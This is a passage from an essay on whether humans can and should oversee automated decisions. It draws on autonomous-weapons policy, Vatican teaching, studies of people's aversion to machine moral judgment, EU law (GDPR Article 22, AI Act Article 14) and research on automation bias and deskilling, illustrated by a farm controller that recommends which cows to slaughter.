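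The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons would address concerns about control, and the ban on targeting people would address concerns about dignity. Under such rules, a ship could probably still use an automatic gun against incoming missiles.

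Requiring an officer to approve every attack would be simpler, but Sparrow didn't expect armies to keep to such a rule for long. In air combat, the officer may have too little time to decide. The weapon also needs a radio link to the officer, which the enemy can jam. Once one country has weapons that work without approval, the others have a strong incentive to build them too. A treaty could weaken that incentive, but only if countries could check one another's weapons. That may be difficult because a weapon may look the same whether or not its software waits for approval.

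### The Church's answer

The Catholic Church holds that some decisions belong only to persons. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a document on AI from two Vatican departments, argues that only the human being is a moral agent, who acts freely, accepts the consequences and can follow a conscience. It quotes Pope Francis's remark that a machine makes "a technical choice among several possibilities", while people can also decide in their hearts. Weizenbaum draws a similar distinction between deciding and choosing.

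*Antiqua et nova* acknowledges that it can be hard to tell who is responsible when an AI system learns. Matthias treats this gap in responsibility as something society has to live with, but *Antiqua et nova* calls for people to be accountable at every stage of a decision, with ultimate responsibility resting on the humans who make it. It holds that whoever uses AI for a task and follows its results remains responsible for the power they have delegated.

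Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in an encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching. He signed it on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The Week's *Vatican issues landmark AI Encyclical* (2026) reports that he calls it morally reprehensible to let autonomous systems make lethal decisions. He is less strict about algorithms that affect who gets credit, work or medical treatment, but he says that they must be transparent, that people must be able to challenge them, and that somebody independent must oversee them.

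Someone who isn't religious could accept this distinction, because a bank can reverse a refused loan but nobody can reverse a death. The Church justifies it by saying that each person has dignity because God created human beings in his image. That dignity doesn't depend on what a person can do, so an unconscious patient has as much of it as a judge. The argument doesn't cover cow 412, so it gives no direct reason to have a person decide about her.

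### Is aversion evidence of a wrong?

Many people share the Pope's reaction. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, a 2018 paper by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, reports nine studies in which participants judged decisions made by people or by machines in driving, law, medicine and war, such as whether to grant a prisoner parole. Participants were more willing to let a person decide. Their belief that machines are less able to think and feel statistically explained part of this preference. The aversion persisted even when the machine's decision had a good outcome. Bigman and Gray tried to reduce the aversion by limiting the machine to advice, making it seem more able to feel, and presenting it as more expert. Some of these changes helped, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

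Later experiments point to a somewhat different explanation. Johanna Jauernig, Matthias Uhl and Gari Walkowitz published two studies in 2022 in which participants' choices affected real payments. People preferred a human who could use discretion to an algorithm that rigidly applied principles of fairness, even though humans had written the principles. They valued the human's freedom to depart from the principles, rather than having a human for its own sake. On this evidence, people mainly fear that a machine won't make an exception for them, though a more flexible machine might. The Americans who rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above other people's, without knowing which was which, also seem to have had no objection to the reasoning itself.

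Widespread disapproval is poor evidence that something is wrong. In 1958, only 4 per cent of Americans polled by Gallup approved of marriage between Black and White people. Bigman and Gray's participants seem to agree with Véliz that feeling matters for moral decisions, but their agreement doesn't make it true.

Aversion to machine decisions can still matter morally, because people care about how they are treated as well as what they get. If a defendant wants a judge to hear her, a court that gives her case to a machine without asking her ignores a reasonable wish, even if the sentence is the same. This gives the court a reason to offer her a choice, but not to deny the machine to someone who trusts it more than the judge. Cow 412 presumably has no opinion about who makes the decision, so only the quality and consequences of the decision matter in her case.

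### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are three exceptions. A company may use such a decision if it is necessary for a contract or if the person has explicitly consented, but the person can then demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The third exception is for decisions authorised by a law that contains suitable safeguards.

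The word "solely" seemed to give companies an easy way to avoid the rule. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of someone who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have had nobody to question, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score, and SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything. This responsibility gap was more ordinary than Sparrow's, and the court closed it by making the credit agency answerable in such cases.

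In February 2025 the court considered the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because she had failed an automated credit check. It said she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. Later that year the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the change.

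Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or welfare claims, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as lifts (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

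The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to military systems. Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, protects only people. If a dairy company lets an automated system send a cow to slaughter, Article 22 gives no one a right to contest the decision.

### Do overseers catch mistakes?

These laws rest on the assumption that reviewers will notice when a system's decision is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green tested that assumption by comparing 41 policies that required some form of human oversight with research on how people use automated advice. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. They follow bad recommendations and overrule good ones, as most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' bail study did. Green thinks such policies can also do harm, because an agency can use the promise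 of human oversight to justify adopting a flawed system, then blame the overseer when the system fails.

A system can also change how much weight its overseer gives to a risk. In 2021 Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen published an experiment in which 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about bail and government loans. Seeing a risk score, which was meant only to help them predict outcomes, improved their predictions but also changed how much risk they would accept. In the loan decisions, it made them more cautious, which reduced the amount of aid by 8.3 per cent.

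An overseer can find it hard to improve a system's decisions, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the barn controller recommends slaughter for 100 cows and is wrong about 10 of them. The farmer overrules it for 10 cows, but chooses them no better than chance. On average, she saves one cow that should live and keeps alive nine that are suffering and won't recover. Nine others are still wrongly slaughtered, so the number of mistakes rises from 10 to 18. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, overruling the controller helps only if she is right more than half the time when she does it.

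If wrongly killing a cow is ten times as bad as keeping one alive too long, even a farmer who overrules the controller's slaughter recommendations at random does slightly more good than harm, since saving one cow counts for 10 and keeping nine others alive too long counts for 9. But that weighting would also mean the controller recommends slaughter far too readily. An engineer could correct this for every cow, which would be better than relying on the farmer's guesses.

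### Staying in practice

An overseer who rarely makes decisions herself may also lose the ability to judge. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the rare, difficult cases, for which they then have less practice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that moral skills can fade in the same way, since people learn to recognise what a situation requires by dealing with many situations.

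Some evidence of this comes from medicine. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When they worked without the AI, they found at least one such growth in 22.4 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before its introduction. The doctors may have been busier or the patients healthier in the later period, so AI may not explain the whole fall. Finding growths also depends more on perception than on moral judgment, but a farmer who no longer notices that an animal is limping can't judge what to do about it.

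Losing a skill isn't always bad. Most people no longer need to know how to shoe a horse, for example. But the Vatican and the AI Act both rely on people who can tell when a system is wrong. If those people lose that skill, the person who answers for a decision may no longer be able to judge it.

Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its plan for human oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system. That would be better than only requiring a reviewer's signature. The agency could gather this evidence the way airports test luggage screeners. Airport X-ray machines sometimes add a picture of a weapon to the image of an ordinary bag, and the airport records whether the screener notices. An agency could give its reviewers some deliberately wrong recommendations, as long as it withdrew them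 before they affected anyone. If the reviewers missed most of them, the agency would know its oversight wasn't working.

Reviewers also need time, authority to change the outcome, and information that the system didn't have. Getting that information would often mean meeting the person or examining the animal, which is expensive and sometimes impossible. Matthias mentions a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to check each result would defeat the program's purpose. It may be better there to use the program without review, tell patients how often it is wrong, and send doubtful samples to a hospital.

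Review is easier for the farmer, who can walk into the barn and examine every cow the controller lists for slaughter. One morning a month, she could also go through the whole herd and make her own list before looking at the controller's. This would keep her in practice, and she could re-examine any cow that was on only one list.
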